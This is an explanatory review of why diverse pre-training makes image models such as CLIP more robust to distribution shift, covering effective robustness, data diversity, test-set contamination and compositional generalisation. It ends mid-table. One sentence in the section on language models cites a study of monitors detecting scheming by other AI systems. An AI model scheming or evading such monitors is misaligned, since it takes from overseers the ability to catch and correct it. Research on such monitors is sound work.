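# Why diverse pre-training makes neural networks more robust to distribution shift

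## How is robustness to distribution shift measured, and what does pre-training add?

A neural network that learns to recognise objects from photographs usually does much worse on drawings of the same objects. ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, is trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It correctly classifies 76.2% of ImageNet photographs outside its training set, but only 25.2% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes. CLIP, another network, matches its 76.2% on the photographs but gets 60.2% on the sketches. These figures come from *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. Why CLIP and similar networks lose less accuracy on such shifts is still partly an open question. They all go through a first round of training on large and varied data, and the candidate explanations start from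 there.

The change from photographs to sketches is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Test data is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it does not. For ResNet-101, new ImageNet photographs are ID and sketches are OOD. The terms fit CLIP less well, because its training images came from across the internet, which contains many sketches. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) defines "ID" relative to the task's own training data, even when a model was trained on other data, and most of the literature does the same.

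Networks fail on drawings partly because of which image properties they use. A *core feature* predicts the label in every distribution under consideration, as the shape of a cow's body does. A *background feature* does not determine the label and may change under shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the standard example of a model that may treat any animal on green grass as a cow because most of its training photographs show cows on pasture and camels on sand. The link between grass and cows is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in training and fails under shift. Sketches remove colour, most texture and often the scenery, so a classifier that depends on those has little information left to use.

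### Pre-training and how people use it

*Pre-training* is a first round of training on broad data, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. CLIP was pre-trained on images and the text that appeared with them online. For each image, the network has to pick out the matching text from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. It computes one vector from the image and one from each snippet, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar. A network's *representation* of an input is the vector of internal activations it computes from that input.

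Engineers can then use a pre-trained network for a task in several ways. In *fine-tuning*, they continue to train the network's weights on data from the task. With a *linear probe*, they freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on top of its representation. *Zero-shot* classification uses no task data. To sort dogs from cats, the user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the description that better matches the image. CLIP reached its 76.2% on ImageNet zero-shot, without any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

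OpenAI also fitted a linear probe to CLIP using ImageNet's labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10% but did not improve average accuracy on seven shifted test sets. Because better performance on the original test set doesn't guarantee better performance under distribution shift, any measure of robustness has to measure the two separately.

### The standard shifts

Most of the evidence comes from a few alternative test sets for ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet Sketch contains the drawings described above. ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes with real photographs that an earlier classifier, ResNet-50,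 misclassified.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The ResNet column is fairly typical, since supervised ImageNet models typically lose more than half their accuracy on sets like these (*Interpreting CLIP*, 2023). The 2.7% in the last row, though, partly reflects how ImageNet-A was built. Its images were chosen because ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101, misclassified them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models below that level score near chance on ImageNet-A, while above it each extra point on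 ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

### Accuracy on the line

ResNet-101 and CLIP are easy to compare because they have the same accuracy on ImageNet. Most pairs of models do not, and a model that is more accurate on the original test set tends to be more accurate on the shifted one too.

Miller and colleagues tested how regular this tendency is. They trained models on one dataset, varying the architecture, the optimiser, the length of training and the number of examples, and measured each model's accuracy on an ID test set and a shifted one. The study covered more than 3,000 models. The two accuracies fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other, provided both axes use a *probit* scale. The probit function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from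 50% to 51%. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the fit has an R² of 0.996 (1 would be perfect). In detailed tests on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images, longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line without moving it above or below. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*.

Miller and colleagues also offer a toy model that produces such a line, and it shows where pre-training could come in. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with centre yμ and spread σ. Under shift, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. A linear classifier with a unit weight vector θ has ID accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Putting in the shifted centre and spread gives

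Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)

The first term on the right is a line with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier. The second is the departure from that line, which depends on how closely the classifier's direction, θ, aligns with the direction of the shift, Δ. If θ comes from the task's training data alone, it is independent of Δ, and two independent directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. θ·Δ is then on the order of 1/√d, or about 0.003 when d is 100,000, so models trained from scratch lie close to the line. But if the pre-training data contains information about Δ, θ and Δ are no longer independent, and the second term can be large and positive, which puts the model above the line.

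This only illustrates a possible mechanism, since photographs are not Gaussian and CLIP is not a linear classifier. But it predicts that the line should persist under added noise only if the noise has the same covariance as the data, and this held up. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that matched the images' covariance.

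For some shifts, no line relates in-distribution (ID) accuracy to accuracy under shift closely enough to be useful. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, the shifted test set comes from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on that hospital's slides.

### Effective robustness

Where there is a line, it can serve as a baseline. Taori and colleagues define the *effective robustness* of a model f as

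ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They fit β to standard models whose only training data is ImageNet, using a logit scale, which behaves much like the probit.

As an invented example, suppose the line for models trained from scratch is Φ⁻¹(shifted) = 0.8 × Φ⁻¹(ID) − 0.8. A pre-trained model scores 84.1% on the ID test and 62% under shift. The probit of 84.1% is 1.0, so the line predicts a probit of 0, which is 50%. The model's effective robustness is 62 − 50 = 12 percentage points. A second model, trained from scratch, scores 93.3% on the ID test (probit 1.5) and 65.5% under shift. The line predicts a probit of 0.4, or 65.5%, so this model's effective robustness is zero, even though it is more accurate than the pre-trained model on the shifted data.

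A model can gain effective robustness by getting worse on the ID test, so high effective robustness is not always desirable. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to images gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 models among them had worst-frame accuracy an average of 8.5 points lower than without that training. The study therefore also reports *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy from an intervention.

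Across 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to improve robustness did little for natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, where effective robustness reached 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. The effect was uneven, though, and one ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNet-V2. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that models pre-trained on large and diverse data show high effective robustness during fine-tuning, whereas randomly initialised models show none at any point in training.

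So pre-training can give a model robustness that no amount of extra training on the task's own data seems to provide, though not under every shift. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found substantial gains for some pre-trained models on ImageNet Sketch and almost none for any on ImageNet-V2. CLIP's style of training alone does not seem to be enough, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers when both learn from the same captioned ImageNet images.

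### Where the measure can mislead

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so it depends on which ID test set is used. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. When ImageNet was the ID test, the YFCC models mostly had higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models. When held-out YFCC images were the ID test, the order mostly reversed. A model tends to score lower on an ID test that does not match its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy on shifted data and makes that prediction easier to exceed.

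Shi and colleagues instead predict shifted accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, fitting a plane rather than a line. For CLIP models trained on LAION, a public dataset of images and text from the web, this reduced average effective robustness from 5.96 points to zero. Part of that drop is a result of using these models to fit the plane. Ready-made LAION models left out of the fit provide a better test. Their average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. CLIP's accuracy on sketches is still just as high, but these results suggest that accuracy on LAION images helps predict accuracy on sketches and renditions in a way that ImageNet accuracy doesn't, which still needs an explanation.

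The line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy may partly result from the choice of test sets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks show it because they contain no harmful change in spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found coherent groups of images within such benchmarks for which the pattern does not hold. A model can therefore be on or above the line on average and still fail badly on a particular group, such as images of cows on sand.

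Whether test data is "out-of-distribution" depends on the training data, which outsiders don't know for many pre-trained models. Taori and colleagues warned in 2020 that the large photo collections used to train the models with the best ImageNet-R scores might contain renditions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about blur and noise, which are common in web images and so no longer new to a model trained on such images. The two-test remedy of Shi and colleagues does not help here, because it requires full knowledge of the training distributions. *OODBench* (2026) instead estimates, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of open models have training data that overlaps with a chosen image set by no more than 5%. It bases its argument about closed models on that result, which assumes that closed training sets resemble open ones.

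The pre-trained models' advantage has five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The simplest is prior exposure, meaning that the pre-training data already contained sketches, or whatever else the test consists of. Pre-training may also give later training a better starting point, which determines how the model extrapolates to inputs unlike any in the task's data. A third explanation is that varied data gives the network more features, so that some still work when the usual ones fail. A fourth is that diverse pre-training separates background features from core ones, giving each its own linear direction in the representation, so that a classifier can ignore the irrelevant directions. Finally, variety may suppress shortcuts, which are rules that work on narrow training data but differ from the intended rule, because a shortcut that succeeds on one kind of data fails on another.

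## Is it the variety of the pre-training data that matters, or its size, labels or training objective?

Most of these explanations depend on the pre-training data being varied, but CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in other ways. It was trained on 400 million images instead of 1.28 million, and with captions instead of class labels. Its training objective is *contrastive*, meaning that it learns to pick out the text that matches each image, and it relies on written prompts at test time. Any of these differences might explain its robustness, and several groups have tried to vary them one at a time.

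### Captions, prompts and the contrastive objective

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested most of these candidates in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. They trained a CLIP model on these images and their text, and a classifier with the same image network on the images and their class labels.

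The two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line. CLIP reached 31.5% on ImageNet, and a classifier trained on 30% of the images reached a similar 29.3%. CLIP did better on ObjectNet (9.1% against 6.0%), worse on ImageNet Sketch (2.7% against 3.6%) and about the same on ImageNet-R (10.9% against 10.8%). At accuracies this low, a modest benefit from captions would be hard to detect. But when the team started training CLIP with OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, ImageNet accuracy rose to as much as 38.3% and effective robustness did not rise.

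They also ran the reverse test, removing the language from data that does make CLIP robust. They took 14.8 million captioned photographs from YFCC and pre-trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same picture. Then they fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, while CLIP scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, so a model can get CLIP's robustness on this data with almost no use of language.

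The contrastive objective does not seem to be the cause either, because networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and similar methods had little or no effective robustness. Changing the prompts affected accuracy a good deal. Some of the hundred or more variations increased effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would, and mixing in guesses lowers accuracy on the original test.

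Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from its more diverse training distribution. In their experiments, replacing ImageNet with YFCC changed robustness when little else changed. But the two collections also differ in where the images came from, how people selected them and how often each class appears, so the experiments don't establish that diversity is the reason.

### The number of images

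For dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues, who had trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of the images. Accuracy fell as the subsets shrank, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same. Taori and colleagues warned that size might start to matter only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

The results from their larger models were inconclusive. The ResNet-101 trained on Google's JFT collection showed no gain in effective robustness, while a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes reached 2.1 points. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels might explain such differences. The images alone can't explain them, because another model that used the same Google collection, with a self-training method called NoisyStudent, reached 1.1 points.

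The size of the pre-training set does matter in one setting. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pre-trained networks on various image sets, then fine-tuned them to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, a task called iWildCam. The shifted test uses photographs from cameras at other locations. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet did clearly better on this test than networks trained from scratch that performed equally well on the unshifted test. Pre-training on 5,000 images gave no benefit, but 25,000 images, about a fifth as many as in the task's own training set, gave a substantial gain, which grew with more images.

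These results are compatible because the extra images come from different places. In the ImageNet experiments, they come from the task's own distribution, so they move a model along the line. In the wildlife experiments, they come from a different distribution and can add information the task's data lacks. But the benefit seems to level off. CLIP models pre-trained on up to 400 million images fell on the same wildlife line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million images from LAION and tested them, without fine-tuning, on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch. Effective robustness did not change noticeably, so dataset size can't explain CLIP's unusual effective robustness, at least within this range.

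### Classes and subclasses

One way to test whether variety matters is to increase it while holding the number of images fixed. The easiest kind of variety to count is the number of classes. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 ImageNet images and varied the number of classes, so that more classes meant fewer images of each. A fourfold difference in the number of classes had no effect on robustness in the wildlife task, and the result was the same with 300,000 images.

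To vary the content of each class, they also grouped ImageNet into 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "furniture", and drew the images for each from 4, 8 or 12 subclasses. Again the lines were almost identical. Pre-training on ImageNet's 600 object classes also gave about the same effective robustness as pre-training on its 400 animal classes, even though every class in the task is an animal.

An insensitive benchmark is not a good explanation for the lack of a difference in the 60,000-image result, because scores on the same test still varied in that range with the number and kind of images. Computer-generated fractals, for example, gave much less robustness than the same number of photographs. Images from the generator Stable Diffusion matched photographs at 150,000 images but fell slightly behind at 1.2 million, perhaps because the generated scenes were less cluttered.

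Taori and colleagues had found the same for ImageNet itself. They trained models on 500, 250 or 125 classes and tested them all on the 125 classes they shared. The number of classes affected accuracy but not effective robustness.

Finer labels can make a network more robust, but how much depends on the shift. When Ramanujan and colleagues merged ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232, robustness on the wildlife task fell only slightly, and even pre-training with five labels gave more robustness than no pre-training. But when they fine-tuned networks on infographics and tested them on sketches, merging to 232 labels removed the whole benefit of pre-training. They chose that pair of styles because, for most other pairs in the same dataset, networks pre-trained on ImageNet fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. Their evidence that class variety matters little therefore comes almost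 entirely from one wildlife benchmark.

### Mixing sources

A dataset can also be varied by drawing its images from many sources. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained separate CLIP models on six data sources, including YFCC, LAION, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet Sketch, while RedCaps, which contains Reddit images, had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. For all six sources, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 followed the same line when plotted against accuracy on ImageNet.

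Mixing sources did not combine these strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between the line for 15 million YFCC images and the line for 15 million LAION images. Training on all 30 million images left it on the same intermediate line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. For any particular shift, then, a model trained on the mixture was less robust than one trained on the better source alone.

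Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a toy model similar to the one for accuracy on the line. Let θ be the direction that separates the two classes in the training data, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the directions that separate them in the ID test and the shifted test. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the class signal is, relative to noise, in each test. For a linear classifier in high dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ [ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)] × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

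The number of training examples cancels out of the slope, so more data of the same kind only moves a model along its line. Pooling two datasets replaces θ with a weighted average of their directions, which always gives a slope between the original two.

Suppose the two tests are equally noisy and the two datasets have equally strong signals. If dataset A's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the ID test and 0.4 with the shifted test, its slope is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If dataset B's cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, its slope is 0.8. An equal mixture of the two has a slope of 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62.

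Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two CLIP models, one trained on each source, gave the same line as training a single model on both. A linear classifier can only average what it learns from the two datasets, but a deep network could in principle also learn from the differences between them that some property of the image is irrelevant. If the single CLIP model learned anything extra from training on both sources, it did not make the model more robust than the averaged pair.

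Feuer, Joshi and colleagues at first seem to have found the opposite in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023). They built JANuS, a mixture of images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC that covers 100 ImageNet classes, and trained ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on it. They report average accuracy on four shifted test sets, not effective robustness.

| Training data | Number of images | ImageNet (100 classes) | Average under shift |
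|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | about 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | about 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |
| JANuS | about 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS with more YFCC images | about 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |

With the same number of images, a model trained on the mixture scored 15 points higher under shift than one trained on ImageNet. It also did better than a model trained on a version of ImageNet with ten times as many images and far more classes. JANuS has an advantage because all its images belong to the 100 test classes. But extra images per class should raise both ID accuracy and accuracy under shift, and here the model with lower ID accuracy has higher accuracy under shift. This result is consistent with dilution, because a mixture can be much better than ImageNet and still be worse than the best dataset in it.

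Feuer and colleagues also found that robustness depends on more than the training data. When trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images, the older VGG-16 architecture scored 25.1% on sketches and the newer VOLO-D5 scored 55.0%. They report that this gain in robustness was disproportionately large compared with the gain in ordinary accuracy.

### Styles and scenes

The clearest evidence for variety comes from experiments that changed the style of the training images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP on sets of comparable size, with the same classes but different mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. A model trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of test sketches correctly. When the training data included all the other styles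 but no added sketches, accuracy rose to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. The other styles therefore gave a little under half the benefit of training on sketches.

Not every added style helped, and some slightly reduced accuracy. Showing the model a style for only some of the tested classes could also backfire. Training on sketches of some tested classes gave 28.1% accuracy on sketches of the rest, compared with 36.9% after training on sketches of unrelated classes. Perhaps the model learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has already seen as a sketch. The model still failed on Quickdraw doodles whenever the training mixture lacked doodles of the tested classes.

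Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary classifiers. These also became more robust as the number of styles increased, which supports Fang and colleagues' view that the data matters more than the language. But CLIP stayed ahead of them throughout, so captions may contribute something that didn't show up in the ImageNet-Captions experiment.

"Diversity" thus covers several quantities, which have different effects, probably because they vary different features of the image. Adding classes to ImageNet gives the network more things to recognise, but in the same kind of photograph. Adding paintings and clip art shows it the same things with different colours and textures, so it can't rely on colour and texture to identify them. On this view, variety helps when it changes the background features that will also differ in the test data and keeps the core features the same. Mixing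 sources would help or hurt depending on how much of this variation each source contains. No experiment has tested this account across all the kinds of variety together, but it fits most of the results.

Research on robots provides some independent evidence that variety matters. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues pre-trained a robot-control model separately on each of three equally large sets of demonstrations, then fine-tuned each version on four tasks, such as making a sandwich. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.33 after pre-training on few scenes, 0.36 after pre-training on few but relevant tasks, and 0.46 after pre-training on the full variety. In familiar conditions, having few scenes lowered the score about as much as having few tasks. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, having few scenes lowered it by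 0.13 and having few tasks by 0.08. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) similarly reports that performance in new places keeps improving with the number of training environments and objects, while extra demonstrations for each environment or object soon stop helping.

### When variety does not help

Other kinds of variety in the robot data were unnecessary or harmful. Shi, Chen and colleagues found that, given enough fine-tuning data, a model pre-trained on a single type of robot could adapt to a new one as well as a model pre-trained on many. The two pre-training sets also differed in quality, so this shows only that many types of robot aren't required. Variety among the human demonstrators made learning harder, because people performed the same movement at different speeds. Unlike variety in the scene, this variation was in the actions the model had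 to predict, so it acted as noise in the labels. Evening out the speeds raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53.

Results for language models are also mixed. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training language models to explain the internal activations of other models. With the number of examples fixed at 400,000, a more varied mixture did better on most tests, and a million varied examples did best. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that models pre-trained on text with very little diversity made severe factual errors out of distribution, and longer training usually could not fix them. High diversity slowed learning and helped only with longer training. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), more varied safety data made models consistently better at detecting scheming by other AI systems, but made no difference or lowered detection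 rates for some other kinds of misbehaviour.

A driving study shows gains and losses in the same model. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving policies in a simulator on frozen features from BLIP-2, a network pre-trained on images and text. One policy learned only from rural roads on dry summer days. Another also learned from the same roads at night, and another from those two environments plus city streets by day. The pre-training is the same throughout, so the variety is in the task's training data. The table gives success rates.

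| Test condition | One environment | Two environments | Three environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer day | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Rural, winter day with snow | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| City, summer day | 60.6% | 70.1% | in training data |
| City, summer day with rain | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |

With 100 simulated drives per condition, differences of a point or two mean little. Among the larger changes, adding city streets greatly improved driving in city rain but worsened it by five points in snow, a drop Mallak and Maalouf attribute to the model's limited capacity to fit several distributions at once. The gain from 60.6% to 70.1% is harder to explain by similarity between the added data and the test, because the added data showed country roads at night and the test was in a city by day.

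Pre-training made a bigger difference than any of these additions. After training only on rural summer days, a policy that learned from pixels alone averaged a 57.2% success rate across the unfamiliar conditions, and one that used BLIP-2 features averaged 88.5%.

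## Has the pre-trained model already seen the test conditions?

In the experiments on image styles, training on sketches helped CLIP recognise sketches more than anything else did. That fits the simplest of the five explanations, prior exposure. If web data already contains sketches, paintings and photographs taken from odd angles, pre-training may just reduce the number of unfamiliar images without making the network better at handling those that remain unfamiliar.

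The web data contains such images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched a version of LAION with about 400 million images for near duplicates of test images. They found near duplicates for 1,553 of the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet Sketch, compared with 18 drawings when they searched ImageNet's own training set.

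CLIP also did better on sketches that resembled its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no similar image in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. But a sketch with many close matches is probably also clear and typical, so it would be easy to classify anyway. Testing whether the matches themselves raise accuracy requires removing them from the training data and retraining the model.

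### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images. They measured the similarity s(t, x) of a test image t and a training image x as the cosine between their representations in an existing CLIP model. Let s*(t) be the highest similarity between t and any image in ImageNet's training set. The team deleted every LAION image x for which

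s(t, x) > s*(t)

for at least one test image t. If the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every LAION image with a higher similarity to that sketch. By this measure, the remaining images are no closer to the test than ImageNet is. The team also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so that the closest match would be equally close in both datasets.

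| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

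Removing the close matches to ImageNet Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. That is roughly 15% of CLIP's advantage over an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which would get about 14% of the sketches right. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, removing each set's close matches changed accuracy by less than half a point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity between training and test images can't explain most of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns features that generalise better because its data is large and diverse.

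However, the procedure equalises only the closest match. In the sketch comparison, LAION still had 8.9 million images after pruning with at least 90% of the similarity needed for removal, while ImageNet had 131,000. The pruning also removed sketches of dogs only where they resembled a test image, and left many sketches of other animals and objects. The team acknowledged this and said that removing a whole style would require a very accurate classifier to find it.

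### Removing every drawing

Much of the same group then built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, which photographs preserve in fine detail and drawings and paintings usually simplify. They then trained classifiers on these labels, applied them to the 200 million LAION images and kept only the confident decisions, which left 57 million natural images, almost all photographs, and 16 million renditions. By this count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

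The team trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images each. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, since some collections of drawings contained photographs. The table gives average accuracy on five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions after this cleaning.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
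| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. A mixture of clear photographs and clear renditions did just as well as the random sample, even though it lacked the sample's many ambiguous images, such as collages. Adding more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. On most sets of renditions, the photographs-only model was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on an equally large random sample, with both 4 million and 57 million training images.

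The team applied the classifiers to the pruned dataset from 2023 and found at least 11 million renditions still in it. The earlier pruning had removed the closest sketches but left most of the drawings and paintings. The 2024 study therefore overturns the conclusion that CLIP's performance on renditions comes mainly from features that generalise to new styles. The earlier measurement still shows that CLIP can do well on a sketch without having seen a close match. Exposure to renditions in general explains most of CLIP's advantage on them, with little explained by exposure to nearly identical images.

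Photographs do help somewhat. The more of them a training set contained, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The photographs-only model also scored 17.8%, well above chance, although the classifier may have left some drawings in its training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not balance the kinds of object in the two collections, which could also affect the comparison.

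### Combining a known style with a known object

If CLIP needs drawings in its training data but not drawings of the tested object, it may be combining two things it learned separately. From photographs it can learn what a dog looks like, and from drawings of other things it can learn how objects look when drawn. Researchers call this ability *compositional generalisation*.

Kempf and colleagues could test for this because they controlled which objects appeared in which style. Their full comparison separates the effect of adding other styles from the effect of adding sketches of unrelated objects. None of the four models in the table was trained on added sketches of the tested objects.

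| Other training images | No added sketches | Sketches of unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% | 27.1% |
| Photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles | 30.1% | 36.9% |

Training on sketches of the tested objects raises accuracy to 44.3%, 24.8 points above training on photographs alone. Adding sketches of unrelated objects instead raises accuracy by 7.6 points, adding the other styles raises it by 10.6, and adding both raises it by 17.4, or about 70% of the gain from direct exposure. The remaining 30% may require sketches of the tested objects, although some of it could be due to the source of the images, because the sketches of unrelated objects came from ImageNet Sketch and the test sketches came from another dataset, DomainNet.

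Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same ability kept CLIP's accuracy high after the 2023 pruning, which left many drawings in the training data. They add that other factors still have to be ruled out.

However, a model that has seen a style and an object separately may still fail to recognize the object in that style. After training on doodles of some objects, CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects, which it had seen in every other style. The team first suspected the captions, half of which named the style. When they used only captions that didn't name the style, CLIP's final representations of doodles became more like those of other images, but accuracy on doodles of the other objects was still only 0.7%.

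The difference was in the network's earlier layers. For each object, the team identified the neurons that contributed most to the classification, and found that doodles shared fewer of them with other styles than those styles shared with each other. A network that processes doodles separately can't easily use what it learned about an object from photographs. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) summarises related evidence that CLIP models do better on new pairings of attributes and objects when their representations separate the two more cleanly.

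### How well the model learned what it saw

A model can be pre-trained on an image without learning much from it. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to measure what a CLIP model had learned. They studied models fine-tuned on several kinds of image, such as product photographs and clip art, and then tested on another kind.

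They compared two ways of predicting which test images such a model would classify correctly. The first was the image's similarity to its closest match in LAION, which predicted accuracy only weakly. The second was an *alignment score*, computed before fine-tuning, which is the cosine similarity between the image's representation and that of a text containing the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". This score predicted accuracy well, with accuracy near zero at the lowest scores and close to perfect at the highest. The *alignment hypothesis* is that a fine-tuned model will do well on a new kind of image if, and only if, pre-training has already aligned the images with their labels.

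Teterwak and colleagues used the score to split five standard benchmarks into "in-pretraining" images, which scored above 0.21, and "out-of-pretraining" images, which scored below it. They left out images that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images that scored above 0.4, which often had the class name in the picture.

| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
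| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0% | 48.1% |
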